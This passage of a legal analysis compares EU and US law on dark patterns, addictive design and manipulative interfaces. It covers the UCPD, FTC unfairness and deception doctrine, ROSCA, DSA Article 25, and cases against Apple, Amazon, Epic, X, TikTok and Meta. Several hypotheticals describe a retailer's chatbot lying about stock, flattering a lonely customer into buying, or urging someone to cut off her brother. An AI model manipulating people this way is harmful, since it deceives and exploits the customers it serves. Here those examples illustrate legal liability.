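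A bank could test this by offering insurance to half its borrowers on the day they sign for the loan and to the other half a week later. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second bought it, the timing would clearly have affected sales. An authority would still have to show that the timing impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, since some borrowers might find it convenient to sign everything at once. But sales records are much easier to obtain than the evidence about users' mental health that the authority might need under the AI Act.

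### Attention as a transactional decision

Most apps that compete for people's time do not charge by the minute, and some are free. Esposito and Ferreira (2024), in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, argue that the UCPD nevertheless bans many of the designs that keep people using these apps. They focus on interfaces that combine data about users with knowledge of human psychology to make people stay longer. Examples include infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and posts that soon disappear.

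These designs work partly through unpredictable rewards. A notification prompts someone to open an app, where they may or may not find something they like. Anticipating a reward can be more powerful than receiving it, so they keep looking. The app uses their behaviour to adjust what it shows them, and infinite scroll removes the point where they might have stopped. Esposito and Ferreira object to techniques that exploit this cycle of craving and reward. They accept that trying to attract attention is not unfair in itself, since publishers and advertisers have always done it.

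They start from the broad reading of transactional decisions in the Trento case and extend it to how often and how long someone uses a platform. They argue that these designs are likely to distort such decisions for the average consumer, because everyone shares the psychological weaknesses involved. They classify the designs as aggressive practices that work through undue influence, which means that a trader exploits a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. They do not regard the designs as misleading, because explaining infinite scroll to people would not free them from its effects.

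The legal scholar Philipp Hacker objects that nobody can be under pressure without noticing it. Esposito and Ferreira reply that social scientists use "pressure" more broadly, and that people may notice pressure without realising how it works. For example, a shopper can feel rushed by a limited offer without knowing that scarcity makes the product seem more valuable. They also point out that the directive covers pressure without physical force, and that the CJEU often prefers the interpretation that better protects consumers. If a court still sided with Hacker, they would rely on the general clause, which does not require pressure. They argue that a platform lacks professional diligence when it undermines its users' autonomy for profit, even if the technique is common.

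Esposito and Ferreira's extension of "transactional decision" to the continued use of a service is less secure than they suggest. The man in Trento entered the shop because he was interested in a laptop, whereas someone who watches a free video feed for another half hour may not be considering any purchase. Their reading has some support, because digital services and digital content are products under the current text of the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)*, and continuing to use a service is somewhat like deciding to keep a product. They also note that the Commission's 2021 guidance mentions "capturing a consumer's attention" among potentially unfair practices. But the guidance does not bind the courts, and the Trento judgment does not decide whether continued use counts.

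Esposito and Ferreira consider an idealised platform and argue that general knowledge about these designs is enough to show a likely distortion. The Compass Banca ruling, which came after their article, would require an authority to establish the effect of a particular design in its circumstances. The ruling also makes it harder to equate exploiting a bias with applying pressure, although a platform that sends a user twenty notifications a day applies more pressure than a bank that presents two contracts together.

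Esposito and Ferreira acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. They cite a review of research on adolescents in which social media worsened well-being for about 10–15%, improved it for a similar share, and had little or no effect on most. This evidence would matter a lot under a harm threshold, but it does not directly answer the question in consumer law, which is whether a design distorts people's decisions. A teenager might spend an extra hour a day on an app because of its design and feel no worse for it. For the UCPD, it would be more useful to compare how long people stay on an app with and without infinite scroll, and platforms are well placed to do this.

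Authorities and consumers may struggle to obtain such comparisons. Esposito and Ferreira would welcome a rule requiring digital businesses to prove their practices are fair, but accept that the CJEU's case law currently rules this out. The European consumer organisation BEUC has asked legislators to change the burden of proof. Its *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) also calls for businesses to switch off potentially addictive features by default, which would spare authorities from proving the effect of each one.

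### Influence outside commerce

The UCPD applies only when a trader deals with a consumer. A trader is someone acting for purposes related to their trade, business, craft or profession, or acting on a trader's behalf. A neighbour who lies about a kettle while selling it privately is normally not a trader. A consumer is someone acting outside their work, so the directive does not protect a café owner whose supplier's chatbot pressures her into ordering kettles for the café.

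The practice must also be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. Practices after the sale can count, as in the UPC case, where the company answered a question about an existing subscription. The requirement excludes a volunteer who releases a free chatbot to spread their religious views, or a campaign group whose chatbot discourages people from voting.

Even a company that is plainly a trader can influence decisions that are not transactional. The UCPD applies if its subscription chatbot falsely tells a woman that the cheaper plan no longer exists, because she may then pay for the expensive one. The chatbot may do her far more damage by persuading her to stop speaking to her brother, but that is not a decision about a product, so an authority might have to rely on the AI Act instead.

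## Substantial injury and materiality in United States law

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices, and the FTC has to prove only one of the two. An unfair practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury. A deceptive practice must mislead people about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choice, but it doesn't have to cost anyone money.

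Suppose a photo-storage app shows its two million customers in the United States a screen with a large button marked "Continue". Pressing the button adds a backup plan at $2 a month. Pale grey text at the bottom of the screen mentions the charge. Half a million customers press the button without noticing the charge, and they pay for an average of five months before they find out. They lose an average of $10 each, or $5 million in total.

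### What makes a practice unfair

The definition of unfairness is in 15 U.S.C. 45(n), a later addition to the Act. The FTC must establish that:

1. the practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to;
2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves; and
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

This test grew out of a political dispute. In the 1970s the FTC used its power over unfair practices against conduct it considered contrary to public policy, which alarmed Congress, according to a speech the FTC later published. The FTC (1980) then set out a narrower policy, centred on injury to consumers, in a letter to two senators. Congress wrote the core of that policy into the Act in 1994 and added that public policy could not be the main reason for calling a practice unfair.

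The FTC had also previously considered whether a practice was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous. It told the senators that it had never relied on this criterion alone and would stop using it, because truly unethical conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy. That assumption was probably safe for the sellers of 1980, who had little reason to manipulate people unless they could take a worthwhile sum from them, but it is less safe for software that can influence millions of trivial choices at almost no cost.

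The FTC does not count trivial or speculative harm as substantial. Most substantial injuries are financial, but unwarranted risks to health and safety can also count, as when a company gave away sample razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them.

In a footnote to the 1980 letter, the FTC accepts that an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". The photo-storage app's customers lost only $10 each, but there were half a million of them, so the FTC could easily show substantial injury. It could also easily do so for the broker's useless €20 report, which would not be an easy case under the AI Act. The FTC sets no minimum for the number of victims or their total loss.

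Emotional harm does not ordinarily count as substantial injury. The FTC would not ban an advertisement merely because it offended some viewers' tastes or beliefs. It may make an exception in extreme cases, which it compares to the harassing late-night calls from debt collectors that a separate law bans. Even then, it expects clear proof of tangible injury, so distress alone would probably not qualify. Under the AI Act, by contrast, significant psychological harm meets the threshold without any accompanying loss.

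Manipulation usually becomes relevant when the FTC asks whether people could have avoided the injury. The FTC normally relies on consumers to compare products and reject the bad ones, and it steps in when a seller creates or exploits something that hinders them from doing this. In one of its examples, a company's servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services. In another, sellers promoted fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients.

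The obstacle in the photo-storage app is the design of the screen. The company could reply that its customers should have read the grey text. If the company's own records show that most people who pressed "Continue" cancelled the plan as soon as they noticed the charge, the FTC could answer that they had probably not meant to buy it. The company's argument would be stronger against a customer who saw the charge in March and was still paying in July, since she could have avoided the later payments.

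Interference with a decision therefore matters in unfairness law mainly because it explains why someone could not avoid an injury. The interference is not itself the injury, so the same misleading button would probably not have been unfair if the backup plan had been free.

### Weighing injury against convenience

Weighing harm against benefits is hardest when a design harms some customers and suits many others. Apple's app store used to accept more purchases for 15 minutes after a customer entered a password, without asking for it again. A parent could enter the password for one item, hand the phone to a child and later find many more charges. One woman reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in a pet hotel game. The FTC alleged that Apple was unfairly billing parents for purchases they had not authorised, and in January 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million.

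Suppose ten million parents use a store like this one, and in a year children run up unwanted charges on 100,000 of the accounts, averaging $40 per account. The $4 million total is a substantial injury, and parents cannot reasonably avoid it if nobody has told them about the 15 minutes.

The benefits weaken the FTC's case. If each parent makes 60 purchases a year during these 15-minute periods and saves five seconds on each, the parents together save about 830,000 hours. At $12 an hour, that time is worth $10 million, two and a half times the injury. On these figures, letting the password last 15 minutes is not unfair.

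But suppose the store could show each parent a single notice explaining how long the password lasts. The ten million parents would each spend five seconds reading it, which is about $170,000 worth of time in total, and the notice would prevent three-quarters of the unwanted charges. Parents who like the arrangement could keep it. Failing to show the notice is therefore unfair, because it causes $3 million of injury for almost no benefit.

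The answer depends on whether the "practice" is the 15-minute period or the failure to explain it, and the FTC's commissioners disagreed about this in Apple's case. Joshua Wright argued in dissent that the majority had not properly weighed the harm to a tiny share of customers against the convenience of the design for the rest. The majority answered that Apple could keep the 15-minute period as long as it told customers about it and obtained their consent. The majority's approach seems better, because a company should not be able to justify a harmful omission with the benefits of a feature it could have offered without the omission. This approach also makes many dark patterns easier to challenge, since a company could often remove the manipulative part of a design at little expense.

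Google settled a similar case in 2014 for at least $19 million. Amazon went to court over its own app store and lost in 2016, and more than $70 million of its charges became eligible for refunds. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a notice about possible new rules on subscriptions, lists the Amazon judgment among several in which courts found unauthorised billing unfair.

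### Deception without financial loss

Deception is often easier to prove than unfairness. Under the FTC's policy statement (1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually misled, or weigh the deception against its benefits.

The reasonable consumer resembles the average consumer of EU law, but the FTC can act even when a practice misleads only a significant minority of reasonable people. The FTC does not protect people from every misunderstanding. It quotes an earlier decision which accepted that a baker in the United States can sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

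A claim is material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose or how they use a product. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express, or if the seller knew or should have known that it was false. The chatbot that invented a shortage of kettles made an express claim that the retailer could easily have checked. The retailer could still try to rebut the presumption, for example with an experiment showing that the claim did not affect sales.

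The FTC also says that deception must be to the consumer's "detriment", but it does not treat injury as a separate requirement from materiality. It explains that injury exists whenever consumers would have chosen differently without the deception, and that injury and materiality are "different names for the same concept". Unfairness law defines injury much more strictly, requiring the consumer to lose something besides an undistorted choice.

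A claim can be material even if the buyer's reason for caring about it is not financial. Suppose a woman pays $30 for a kettle because the retailer's chatbot tells her that a factory in Ohio made it, and her grandfather used to work there. The kettle actually comes from another country, but it boils water just as well as an American one and costs no more. She has lost no money, but the claim was material because it determined which kettle she bought.

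The FTC does not ask whether such preferences are objectively justified. It cites the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Algoma Lumber Co.* (1934) for this principle. Companies on the Pacific coast were selling wood from the ponderosa pine as "California white pine", although botanists classed the tree as a yellow pine. True white pine lasted longer and cost more. The FTC filed complaints against fifty manufacturers and ordered thirty-nine of them to stop. Twelve of those thirty-nine appealed and won, partly because the appeal court thought the woods were so nearly equal that buyers suffered no injury even if the name misled them.

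The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the woods were not equal, and that the practice would have been wrong even if they were. Saving buyers money would not excuse the companies either, because a buyer who orders one thing and receives another is still wronged. He wrote that the public is "entitled to get what it chooses", even if the choice is based on caprice, fashion or ignorance.

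The Court could have reached the same result on narrower grounds, since it accepted that ponderosa was inferior. Algoma was also partly about competition, because honest dealers were losing orders to companies that used the misleading name. In 1934 section 5 covered only unfair methods of competition, and Congress did not add unfair or deceptive practices until 1938. Still, Cardozo treated the appeal court's view of equal woods as a legal error, and the FTC has since applied his reasoning to consumers.

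Algoma protects even a capricious choice against false description, but it helps less against other manipulation. Suppose the chatbot tells the truth about the kettle's origin, detects that the customer is lonely and flatters her until she buys it. If she has no false belief about the product or the chatbot, the FTC would have to argue unfairness, which requires actual or likely substantial injury. In the EU, an authority might treat the same conduct as undue influence without showing any loss. Some American rules outside section 5 also go further, including the ban on "abusive" practices in consumer finance and California's definition of a dark pattern.

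Small stakes can also affect which deception cases the FTC brings. If a product is inexpensive, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, the FTC examines a case closely before issuing a complaint. It reasons that a seller who lies about such a product will lose repeat customers. That reasoning holds up fairly well for a claim that a tea tastes strong, which buyers can check by drinking it, but badly for a claim about where the tea grew, which most buyers can never check. The policy guides only the FTC's choice of cases, so a lie about an inexpensive product can still be unlawful.

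### Subscriptions and the largest cases

Several of the FTC's dark-pattern cases rest on a separate statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). It applies to online "negative options", in which a seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. Free trials that turn into paid subscriptions are a common example. The FTC explains that a company may charge for a negative option only if it:

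- clearly discloses all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information;
- obtains the customer's express informed consent before charging; and
- provides a simple way to stop recurring charges.

None of these conditions refers to injury. The photo-storage app would breach the consent condition by adding its backup plan to half a million accounts, even if every customer was later glad to have it. Without ROSCA, the FTC would have to prove unfairness or deception.

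ROSCA also makes it easier for the FTC to obtain money from companies. A breach of ROSCA counts as a breach of an FTC rule, so the FTC can seek a civil penalty for a first violation, which it generally cannot do under section 5 alone. Refunds under section 5 have also been harder to obtain since 2021, when the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use its usual type of lawsuit to recover consumers' money.

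The largest case so far is about Prime, Amazon's paid membership. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people without their consent and deliberately made it difficult to leave. At checkout, the button that started a Prime membership was much more prominent than the option to buy without one. Members who wanted to cancel had to click through several pages of warnings and offers, a process Amazon's staff named "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. The FTC relied on both ROSCA and unfairness.

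On 17 September 2025 a judge ruled for the FTC on part of its ROSCA claim, because Amazon had collected billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. The FTC did not have to show how much anyone had lost as a result. Eight days later Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people. The refunds average about $43 per person, an amount few people would sue over.

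The FTC's case against Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, did not involve subscriptions, so the agency relied entirely on unfairness. Players could buy virtual items by pressing a single button, and the button layout was confusing and inconsistent. Some players bought items by accident while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to look at an item more closely. In December 2022 Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds, as well as a $275 million penalty in a separate case about children's privacy.

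The FTC also alleged that Epic had locked the accounts of players who disputed charges with their card companies, cutting the players off from items they had already paid for. The FTC made a similar unfairness allegation against the food-delivery company Grubhub, according to Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does*. Grubhub's fraud-detection system blocked diners who had loaded large or multiple gift cards, and froze their balances. More than 97% of those it blocked in one month never regained access. Neither allegation depends on showing that the company influenced a decision, since losing access to something one has paid for is enough of an injury if many people suffer it.

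| Case | Main practice | Legal basis | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2014 | Billing parents for children's purchases in apps | Unfairness | At least $32.5 million in refunds |
| Google, 2014 | The same | Unfairness | At least $19 million in refunds |
| Amazon app store, 2016 | The same | Unfairness | Over $70 million eligible for refunds |
| Epic Games, 2022 | Accidental purchases and locked accounts | Unfairness | $245 million in refunds |
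| Amazon Prime, 2025 | Enrolment without consent and difficult cancellation | ROSCA and unfairness | $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty |
| Doxo, 2026 | Posing as an official payment site, late disclosure of fees and automatic enrolment | Deception, ROSCA and a financial privacy law | $2.1 million |
| FleetCor, 2026 | Unauthorised fees and exaggerated savings | Unfairness and deception | $100 million in refunds |

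### The "click to cancel" rule

The FTC can also declare a specific practice unfair or deceptive by rule. It then considers the harm once, when it makes the rule, instead of proving substantial injury in every case. Its existing rule on negative options dates from 1973 and covers plans such as book clubs, which announce each month's book and send it unless the member declines. In 2024 the FTC's staff estimated that only 25 sellers were still subject to it.

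In October 2024 the FTC voted three to two to extend the rule to every kind of negative option in every medium. The amended rule would have required companies to disclose material terms, obtain separate consent to the recurring charge and make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. It resembled ROSCA but was more detailed and also covered sales in person, by post and by telephone.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck down the whole rule on procedural grounds in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply with all of it. The FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of a rule change's costs, benefits and alternatives when the change will have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The FTC had initially estimated a smaller effect and did not publish one.

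An administrative judge later found the estimate of less than $100 million implausible. About 106,000 businesses offered negative options, so the cost could stay below that figure only if each needed fewer than 23 hours of professional help, even at the lowest rates. The FTC accepted the finding but went straight to a final analysis, which it published with the finished rule. The Eighth Circuit held that businesses had lost a real opportunity to argue for less burdensome alternatives.

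The judges did not decide whether the FTC had the power to make such a broad rule. The businesses had argued that the rule was not specific enough, and that the FTC had not shown that unfair or deceptive subscription practices were prevalent across the economy. Challengers would probably raise both arguments again if the FTC adopted the same text with the missing analysis. The ruling did not affect ROSCA's own requirement of a simple way to cancel online.

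In March 2026 the FTC began again by asking the public whether it needed a new rule and what the rule should contain. It reported that complaints about negative options had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. It asked whether a company acts unfairly or deceptively if it offers a discount to a customer who is trying to cancel, instead of promptly ending the subscription. A customer may welcome a lower price, and declining one offer takes a few seconds, but six offers on six pages may take so much time and patience that she gives up and pays for another year. The FTC also asked how many people accept these offers, how much they save and how much longer cancellation takes for the rest. It would need this information to weigh injury against benefits.

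The notice does not change companies' duties, and ZwillGen's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) says an amended rule is probably years away. Some local rules already go further. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start, according to Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett's *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (2026).

### Enforcement in 2026

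The FTC has continued to bring cases without the broader rule. In July 2026 it filed a complaint against Genesis Tech, a network of apps. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) describes a $1.99 charge that became $45 a month and a cancel button that led nowhere. GoLocalProv's *Travel App Hopper to Pay $35M to Settle FTC Allegations* (2026) reports that the companies behind the Hopper travel apps agreed that month to pay $35 million to settle allegations that they charged fees without consent.

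Doxo, a bill-payment website, settled with the FTC in August for $2.1 million. The FTC relied on three statutes, according to National Law Review's *FTC Secures $2.1 Million Settlement with Bill Payment Firm Doxo* (2026). It alleged deception under section 5 because Doxo's advertisements made people think they had reached their utility's or lender's official payment site, and because Doxo disclosed a delivery fee only in greyed-out text at the last step. It alleged that Doxo breached the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, by using false statements to obtain customers' financial information. It used ROSCA to challenge a subscription that began automatically when customers clicked to read the terms of service. A customer who noticed that subscription at once and cancelled before paying would have lost almost nothing, but the design would be just as objectionable.

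The payments company FleetCor agreed in September to pay $100 million, after courts found its practices both unfair and deceptive. The FTC alleged that FleetCor exaggerated the savings from its fuel cards and charged hundreds of millions of dollars in unauthorised fees, according to Mondaq's *FTC Updates (September 14–25, 2026)* (2026). Some customers had to pay late fees even though they had paid on time, an injury they could hardly have avoided.

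FleetCor's customers were mainly small businesses, so section 5 protects some buyers whom the UCPD does not. If a supplier's chatbot pressures the café owner into buying kettles, the FTC could treat her as a consumer. The FleetCor case took almost seven years. National Law Review's *FTC Announces $100 Million Settlement Over Fuel Card Marketing and Fee Practices* explains that the FTC first sued in 2019 and had to begin a second, administrative action after a 2021 Supreme Court decision limited its power to recover money.

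In late October the FTC sued Toast, alleging hidden fees and unlawful subscription practices. The FTC and 20 states also sued the retailer Dollar General for allegedly charging more at the till than the price on the shelf, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026). Dollar General's alleged practice doesn't require a sophisticated interface, but it is a good example of many small losses adding up.

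The FTC is also considering software that treats each customer differently. It has opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and in August 2026 it published a draft policy on personalised pricing, which means using someone's data to estimate how much they will pay and setting their price to match. According to Mondaq's *FTC Updates (August 17-21, 24-28)* (2026), the FTC warns in the draft that a retailer may mislead people by suggesting that everyone pays the same price when they do not, and that secretly collecting or using personal data to set prices may itself break the law.

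Whether the FTC argues deception or unfairness could decide such a case. Suppose an online shop charges one customer $33 for a kettle and her neighbour $28. If the shop implies that everyone pays the same price, the FTC could argue deception, since many people would look elsewhere if they knew the shop had raised the price for them. If the shop discloses that its prices vary by customer, the FTC would probably have to prove unfairness. The customer could then avoid the injury by shopping elsewhere, and the FTC would have to weigh what she overpaid against what her neighbour saved.

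## Free and informed choice in the Digital Services Act

People make many decisions online that have little to do with buying, such as whose posts to read and which accounts to trust. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act protects these decisions too, but only on online platforms. Under the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union, a platform's provider must not design, organise or operate its interface in a way that:

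1. deceives users;
2. manipulates users; or
3. otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions.

The article does not mention harm, loss or injury. It also does not require intent, since recital 67 covers practices that distort or impair users' choices "either on purpose or in effect".

Suppose a free video platform offers two feeds. One shows the newest videos from the people a user follows, and the other shows videos selected by an algorithm. A man chooses the first. Every morning the platform asks him again, with a large blue button marked "Try the other feed" and a small grey link marked "Not now". On the ninth morning he presses the blue button to stop the platform from asking. He loses nothing by switching, and he quite likes the new feed.

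The platform has used two techniques from recital 67 without lying to the man. It repeatedly asked him to make a choice he had already made, and it made one answer more prominent than the other. The recital's other examples include default settings that are very difficult to change and services that are much harder to cancel than to join. Article 25 has no harm threshold, so the platform cannot defend itself by pointing out that he likes his new feed.

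Recital 67 states that dark patterns can lead people into decisions with "negative consequences for them", and that they include designs which may not be in users' interests. This wording gives platforms a weak argument that harm is necessary, because "can" and "may" describe what often happens, not what an authority must prove.

Under the recital, platforms may also approach users directly and offer them new services, and advertising that complies with EU law is not in itself a dark pattern. The video platform could therefore tell the man about its other feed, though it would struggle to justify asking him nine times. Some allowance of this kind is necessary because the recital is also directed against "nudging" users. Read literally, that would rule out many designs, since every screen has to put some option first.

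### How much "materially" adds

Grammatically, "materially" applies only to the third trigger, so on the plainest reading deception and manipulation are unlawful even when the decision is unimportant. But the word "otherwise" suggests that deceiving people is one way of materially distorting their decisions, and recital 67 defines dark patterns in general as practices that materially distort or impair choices. On that reading, a platform that lied about the year it was founded would breach Article 25 only if the lie mattered to a decision its users made.

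The third trigger is also looser than the UCPD's test because it requires an effect only on people's ability to decide, whether or not they decide differently. If the man would have tried the other feed anyway, the daily question might still have impaired his ability to choose freely, but an authority would struggle to show this unless the question had changed some other users' choices.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which concerns the social network X, is the best official guide to what "materially" excludes. The Commission accepted that Article 25 should not burden design elements of minor relevance to a service's core functioning and to how people use it. It therefore measures importance by the design's role in the service, not by what anyone loses. The daily question would probably be important enough, because the choice of feed determines almost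 everything the man sees, but a similar question about menu colours probably would not.

On this view, "materially" excludes some trivial choices but still covers some low-stakes steering, because a choice can be central to a service and matter little to the person making it.

### What the two limits leave

Article 25 binds only online platforms, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores, which store information at their users' request and make it available to the public. A retailer that sells only its own goods is not normally a platform, even if its website includes customer reviews, because the definition excludes minor features that are purely ancillary to another service. The article would therefore not cover a chatbot on such a retailer's website that gives customers false low-stock warnings. Most businesses with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover of €10 million or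 less are also exempt.

The other limit is Article 25(2), which exempts from the ban practices covered by the UCPD or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. This exemption may leave little for the ban to cover. For example, the UCPD covers the video platform's daily question if deciding how to use a free service is a transactional decision, as Esposito and Ferreira's reading implies. If the blue button also records the man's consent to the use of his viewing history, the GDPR covers at least that part.

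Article 25 might then not apply, even though the question closely matches two of the three practices that Article 25(3) lists for possible Commission guidelines. The third practice is making a service harder to leave than to join, which the UCPD usually covers when the user is a consumer.

The more broadly courts read the UCPD, the less Article 25 reaches. This could leave some users worse off, since they would lose Article 25's looser test and have to rely on the UCPD's stricter one. How much Article 25 still reaches depends largely on the meaning of "covered". If it means every practice that the other laws regulate, a design that the UCPD regulates but allows cannot breach Article 25 either. If it means only the practices they prohibit, Article 25 could still prohibit that design. Recital 67 uses the same word without explaining it.

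Article 25 applies most clearly where the user is not a consumer or the decision is not commercial. It could protect a café owner who has to click through six screens to close her business account on a marketplace. It could also apply to a social network that hides the form for reporting illegal posts.

### The decision against X

The European Commission adopted its first non-compliance decision under the DSA in December 2025. The decision rests partly on Article 25(1), according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The case began with the blue badge that Twitter (renamed X in 2023) started giving to well-known people in 2009 after checking their identity. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk's takeover, the company began selling the badge for $7.99 a month. People impersonating public figures and companies bought it, and Twitter paused sales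 after two days. It resumed them that December with extra conditions, such as a verified phone number, but subscribers still did not have to prove who they were.

The European Commission found that the badge deceived the people who saw it, because its design and the word "verified" suggested checks that X no longer made. The Commission calculated from X's figures that staff spent less than 90 seconds on the average application. Users had to click three times to find out what the badge now meant. In a survey the Commission cited, more than half of respondents wrongly thought the badge still required proof of identity.

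X replied that looking at a badge is not a decision. The Commission answered that Article 25(2) excludes practices covered by the UCPD, so the "decisions" in Article 25(1) need not be economic. It concluded that they include deciding whether an account is authentic. The Commission is right that the decisions need not be economic, but this does not quite show that judging an account authentic is a decision rather than just a belief. Its conclusion is easier to defend by considering what people do next. For example, someone who believes that an account belongs to an airline may send it their booking details.

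X also objected that the Commission had not tested the badge on average users. The Commission considered such tests disproportionate in a straightforward case, and pointed out that the UCPD's average consumer test is not statistical either. It added that the evidence needed depends on the case. A design like the video platform's daily question, which contains no false statement, may therefore require more evidence.

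The decision does describe harm. For example, a travel company's customer complained to what looked like the company's account about a missing refund, but the account was a "verified" fake that tried to defraud them. The Commission used such incidents to confirm that the badge was deceptive, and its finding of a breach did not depend on how much anyone had lost. It also dismissed X's claim that paid verification was meant to reduce fake accounts as irrelevant. Under American unfairness law, the FTC would have had to weigh any such benefit against the injury.

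Harm can still affect the fine. X's €120 million fine reflected the gravity, duration and impact of three infringements, according to *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026). The badge accounted for €45 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*, and the rest was for infringements involving advertising records and researchers' access to data.

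Musk, X and xAI Holdings each challenged the decision at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, as Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports. xAI Holdings argues, among other things, that the Commission stretched "free and informed decisions" to cover users' general perception of a service, according to the official notice of its case, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). If the court agrees, Article 25 could stop covering many of the practices that Article 25(2) leaves to it.

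### Addictive design and systemic risk

The European Commission is also investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks that its subscriptions create for elections and public debate, as Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require. These articles apply only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks" from the design and use of their services, including serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.

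The Commission's findings on addictive design belong here rather than under Article 25. *Press-Release Governance* (Julian Morgan, Verfassungsblog, 2026) makes this point about the first TikTok case and the Meta case. An earlier Verfassungsblog analysis (2026) also linked the first TikTok finding to Article 28, which protects minors, though the Commission's press release named no articles.

| Case | Practice | Articles | Stage | Fine |
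|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, December 2025 | Selling a "verified" badge without meaningful checks | 25(1) | Final decision, challenged in court | €45 million of the €120 million total |
| TikTok, February 2026 | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations | 34 and 35, apparently also 28 | Preliminary finding | None so far |
| Facebook and Instagram, July 2026 | The same features | 34 and 35 | Preliminary finding | None so far |
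| TikTok, November 2026 | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image | 34 and 35 | Preliminary finding | None so far |

A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for a turnover of $186 billion in 2025. The DSA's maximum fine, 6% of turnover, would be about $11 billion on that figure. TikTok called the February finding "entirely meritless".

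In the July case, Meta allegedly failed in both its assessment and its remedies. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded available information about how long minors used the services at night, its time-management tools were easy to dismiss, and its parental controls took time and technical skill to understand. The Commission suggests switching off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, adding effective screen-time breaks and making recommendations less focused on engagement.

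Article 25 seems a natural basis for such cases, since the Commission describes people scrolling in "autopilot mode", but Meta could reply that the UCPD already covers these features, particularly if the decision to keep scrolling is transactional. Articles 34 and 35 have no exclusion for practices covered by the UCPD, and they also suit practices that involve the whole service. Isola (2026) argues in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that addictive design involves the whole service and is not just a single dark pattern. In the same month as the first TikTok finding, the Commission opened proceedings against the online retailer Shein over rewards such as points for using its app.

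The drawback of using Articles 34 and 35 is that harm becomes relevant again, though in a different way from the AI Act. The Commission has to show that the platform assessed a risk badly or did too little about it, but not that the design caused any harm. How much a platform must do still depends on how severe and how probable the harm is.

TikTok's ratings show how uncertain such judgements can be. In its 2025 risk report, TikTok rated harm from "online engagement" as likely and medium-high in severity, and rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, objects that TikTok supported the medium rating with figures on removing rule-breaking videos. A rabbit hole can consist entirely of permitted videos that become harmful through repetition, so those figures do not show whether the safeguards work.

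The November finding comes close to a complaint about free choice. TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to their explicit requests to see less of something, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. Suppose one woman presses "not interested" on videos about extreme dieting and another presses it on videos about fishing, but each keeps getting videos on the topic she rejected. The algorithm has overridden both women's choices, but only the first faces an obvious risk to her health, so Articles 34 and 35 are much more likely to help her. Article 25 might help both if the button misleads people about how much control it gives them, but the Commission's finding concerns the risk to mental health.

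Morgan doubts that the addictive-design cases would survive in court. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention autoplay or infinite scroll, and the Commission has not used its power to issue guidelines on addictive design, so companies could argue that they could not have foreseen what the Commission would demand. This objection has some force against a specific demand, such as switching off autoplay by default, although the Commission has so far presented such changes only as examples. It is weaker against the finding that Meta assessed the risks badly, because a company with information about how long children use its apps at night should not need guidelines to know that it should consider that information.

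The courts may not settle the matter soon. The Commission took almost 17 months to go from preliminary findings against X to a final decision. At the same pace, it would decide on Facebook and Instagram in about December 2027, and any appeal would come after that.

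## Bans that need no proof of harm: blacklists and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Cases about manipulative design take a long time partly because an authority has to show what the design does to people. With a blacklist, lawmakers judge a practice once, when they list it, and an authority then has to prove only that a trader used it.

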